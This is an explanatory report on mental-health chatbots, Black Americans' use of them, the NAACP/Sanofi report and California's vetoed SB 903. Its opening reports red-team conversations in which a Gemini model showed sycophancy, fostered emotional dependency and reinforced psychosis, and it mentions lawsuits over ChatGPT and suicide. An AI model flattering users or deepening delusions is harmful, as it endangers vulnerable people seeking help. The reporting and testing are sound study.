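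Rein and colleagues also collected 20 longer conversations, of about 40 exchanges each, between Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and trained testers trying to make it fail. The testers recorded sycophancy in 15 conversations, emotional dependency in 10, and reinforcement of psychosis in 10. These counts come from one small model and don't measure how often ordinary conversations go wrong, but they show that a model can respond safely to a single alarming message and still fail under sustained pressure.

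In 2025, OpenAI faced seven lawsuits claiming that ChatGPT had driven people to suicide and delusions, according to an Associated Press report cited by Ueda and colleagues.

People like being agreed with, so users' satisfaction is weak evidence that a chatbot has helped them. The 85 percent of users in KFF's poll who were at least somewhat satisfied may include people who got better, people who only enjoyed the conversation, and a few whom the chatbot made worse. Measuring symptoms before and after, as the Therabot trial did, avoids much of this problem.

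### Whether chatbots replace human care

A chatbot could do harm by keeping people from seeing a therapist, even if it never gave a bad answer, or do good by persuading them to see one. In the survey by Ueda and colleagues, 28 percent of the AI users who had ever seen a mental health professional had gone less often since they started using AI, 14 percent had gone more often, and the rest had noticed no change.

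The pattern depends heavily on whether people were still in treatment:

| AI users who had seen a professional | Number | Went less often | Went more often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Currently in treatment | 172 | 15.7% | 25.6% |
| In treatment only in the past | 339 | 34.8% | 8.6% |
| Black respondents | 90 | 31.1% | 18.9% |
| White respondents | 276 | 27.5% | 14.5% |

Among current patients, more had increased their visits than had reduced them. Of the 145 people who reported fewer visits, 118 were no longer in treatment, and many of them may have stopped because they recovered, moved or lost their insurance. But that group would also include anyone who quit therapy because of ChatGPT, so the figures for current patients leave out the clearest cases of replacement.

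Black and White respondents gave similar answers. The shares who went to therapy less often differed by 3.6 points, with a margin of error of about 11 points, and Black respondents were also slightly more likely to have gone more often. The survey therefore gives no sign that chatbots reduce therapy attendance more among Black users than among White users, but with only 90 Black respondents, it could easily have missed a moderate difference.

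These are people's own impressions, from an opt-in sample, and the question went only to people who had been in treatment at some point. Their answers can't show whether a chatbot stops someone from looking for a first therapist, which may matter more for Black adults because fewer of them have had care. KFF's finding that 42 percent of those who used AI for mental health followed up with a professional doesn't show whether this happens either.

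Heavy users are a greater concern because they are the most exposed to the failures that appear in crises and long conversations. Ueda and colleagues put 99 people in this small group, including everyone who used AI for mental health daily and those who used it for at least an hour on three or four days a week. About half of the heavy users who had ever seen a professional had cut back on seeing one. On average, respondents rated human professionals well above AI, but heavy users rated the two about equally. The adjusted odds of being a heavy user were 2.77 times as high for Black respondents as for White ones (95 percent confidence interval 1.62 to 4.74), and 2.42 times as high for people with recent suicidal thoughts as for those without.

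Someone who has a therapist can still confide suicidal thoughts only to a chatbot. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old health policy analyst who told the chatbot about her suicidal thoughts but not her therapist, her parents or her best friend. She later died. Her therapist could have acted on the information, but one case can't show that she would have told a person if she had not had a chatbot.

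### What the NAACP proposes

The NAACP, the largest US civil rights organization, wants to make AI work better for Black patients and to fix the shortages around it. Its report with the drugmaker Sanofi, *AI Fluency is a Challenge on Both Sides of the Exam Room*, came out in November 2026. The report covers health care generally, not just mental health, and draws on national datasets and input from nearly 23,000 people.

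The NAACP report mainly warns that AI could widen health disparities if Black communities still lack clinics, internet access and fair treatment. Chris Pernell, who directs the NAACP Center for Health Equity, said that designers must build in fairness from the beginning, "not as patchwork fixes." *NAACP Warns AI Could Worsen Black Health Disparities* (San Bernardino American News, 2026) reports the finding that one in three Americans lives in a "healthcare desert." All 154,000 Black residents of the Mississippi Delta live more than 25 miles from a hospital rated four or five stars. Nearly two-thirds of Black adults consider racial bias a major problem in health care, and one-third expect AI to make it worse.

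Some of these numbers are only loosely related to chatbots and mental health. Distance to a highly rated hospital matters much less for weekly therapy, which people can often have by video, than for a heart attack. The report also says that 19 percent of people who use AI for health information do so because they couldn't afford a provider. This matches KFF's figure for users of all races, so it is probably the same evidence rather than new support for the claim that Black Americans turn to chatbots because of cost.

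The report recommends that communities expand broadband, teach people to use AI and other digital tools, strengthen local health education and press for fair technology policies. About 3.8 million Black Americans, fewer than one in ten, live in homes without a broadband subscription, and some of them can use a chatbot on a phone. Expanding broadband may therefore help mental health most by improving access to video appointments with human therapists, which need a better connection.

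Training could teach people to notice when a chatbot is only agreeing with them, and remind them that the company behind it receives what they type. It can't help them notice advice the chatbot left out, such as medication for ADHD. Clinicians need training too, but San Bernardino American News reports that clinics serving poor patients worry they can't afford it.

Sanofi calls itself an "AI-powered" company and has a commercial interest in people accepting AI in medicine. That interest is relevant to the report's recommendation of more fluency with AI, although the report hardly promotes the technology. The recommended steps are also mostly for communities to take, and would place fewer demands on chatbot companies than a law could.

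### California's bill on AI therapy

Some states have tried to restrict AI therapy by law. In August 2025, Illinois enacted the Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, which bars AI from providing therapy or making therapeutic decisions. California's legislature passed a bill with the same name in 2026, SB 903, written by Senator Steve Padilla, a Democrat from San Diego. LegiScan's *CA SB903* (2026) records final votes of 74 to 1 in the Assembly and 40 to 0 in the Senate. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 30. Lawmakers can override a veto with two-thirds of each house, and both votes were well above that, but overrides are rare.

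Padilla wanted to draw a line between using AI to support clinicians and letting it practice psychotherapy, according to Ibarra (2026), in *As AI ‘Therapists’ Dish Out Advice*. The final text, available in GovBuddy's *SB 903* (2026), would have prohibited companies from advertising a companion chatbot as a therapist or claiming that it provides therapy. In psychotherapy services, it would also have required a licensed professional to review and approve an AI system's work before the system could:

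- make treatment decisions or produce diagnoses and treatment plans
- detect a patient's emotions or mental state
- assess how urgently someone needs therapy
- communicate with patients as part of their treatment, unless the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved or cleared the tool for that use and it met federal privacy rules

Therapists could still have used AI to schedule appointments, process bills, keep notes and find referrals. They would have needed a patient's consent to use AI to record or transcribe a session, and accepting a general terms-of-use agreement would not have counted as consent. AI could also have given patients a standard questionnaire and sent a professional the score, or suggested that someone in serious distress talk to a professional.

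The bill was narrowed before it passed. The April version would have allowed only licensed professionals to provide therapy, and it counted "emotional support, reassurance, or empathy" in a clinical or professional setting as psychotherapeutic communication. The final version dropped that phrase and excluded general wellness guidance. But it was stricter about AI communicating with patients, requiring approval or clearance where the April version would have required only consistency with FDA guidance on low-risk wellness products.

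The veto leaves other California laws in place. A 2025 law, AB 489, confirmed that the ban on falsely claiming a health care license applies to AI, and that regulators can act against the companies that develop or deploy it. In September 2026, Newsom also signed SB 1119, which adds protections for minors who use companion chatbots, but not for adults. It requires independent child safety audits and lets a child who has suffered actual harm, or a parent, sue over violations, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026).

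### Protection or lost help

The Senate Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection Committee warns in its analysis, *SB 903 (Padilla)* (2026), that people with limited access to health care or less familiarity with health and technology may be more likely to trust a system that sounds authoritative. The California Psychological Association and the state's association of marriage and family therapists, which supported the bill, argued that AI cannot be legally or ethically accountable for a patient as a clinician is. No board licenses ChatGPT, so patients cannot report it to one as they could a negligent therapist.

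These organizations also represent people who would lose work if patients switched to chatbots, but that doesn't invalidate their argument about accountability. The crisis tests partly support their claim that AI doesn't reliably respond to danger. Padilla's claim that AI can't replicate empathy is weaker, at least for the empathy patients can perceive, because chatbots score well on showing it.

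The California Medical Association and the California Hospital Association objected to the April version of the bill because they thought its vague definitions would discourage clinicians from using helpful tools and add paperwork. They did not oppose the idea of regulating AI therapy. Later amendments may have addressed some of their concerns.

A more serious objection for Black patients is that banning AI therapy doesn't increase the number of therapists. Padilla himself acknowledged a shortage of treatment. If a chatbot is worse than a therapist but better than nothing, restricting it leaves people who can't see a therapist worse off, even if it protects those who can. Therapists and AI developers interviewed for *What AI mental health support looks like as California sets new limits* (Vargas, 2026) said the technology can still serve as a support tool.

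How much help SB 903 would have removed depends on the kind of chatbot. A tool built to treat depression, such as Therabot, would probably have needed either FDA approval or clearance, or a professional to review its messages. A small developer making a tool for Black users might not be able to afford clearance. But clearance would give patients a reason to trust the tool, and without some such requirement companies have little incentive to run trials. Lawmakers could reduce this conflict between cost and evidence by paying for trials of promising tools in places with few therapists, and by requiring enough Black participants to show whether the tools work for them.

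The bill would have left general-purpose chatbots largely unaffected. It defined psychotherapeutic communication as communication in a clinical or professional setting, and its advertising ban applied to companies that present a chatbot as a therapist. People could still have asked ChatGPT how to get through a panic attack, looked up the side effects of an antidepressant, talked about a racist manager or rehearsed what to say at a first appointment. The bill also exempted peer support and religious counseling, which many people use instead of therapy. Its strictest requirements would thus have applied to tools designed for treatment, and not to the conversations that most Black chatbot users are probably having.
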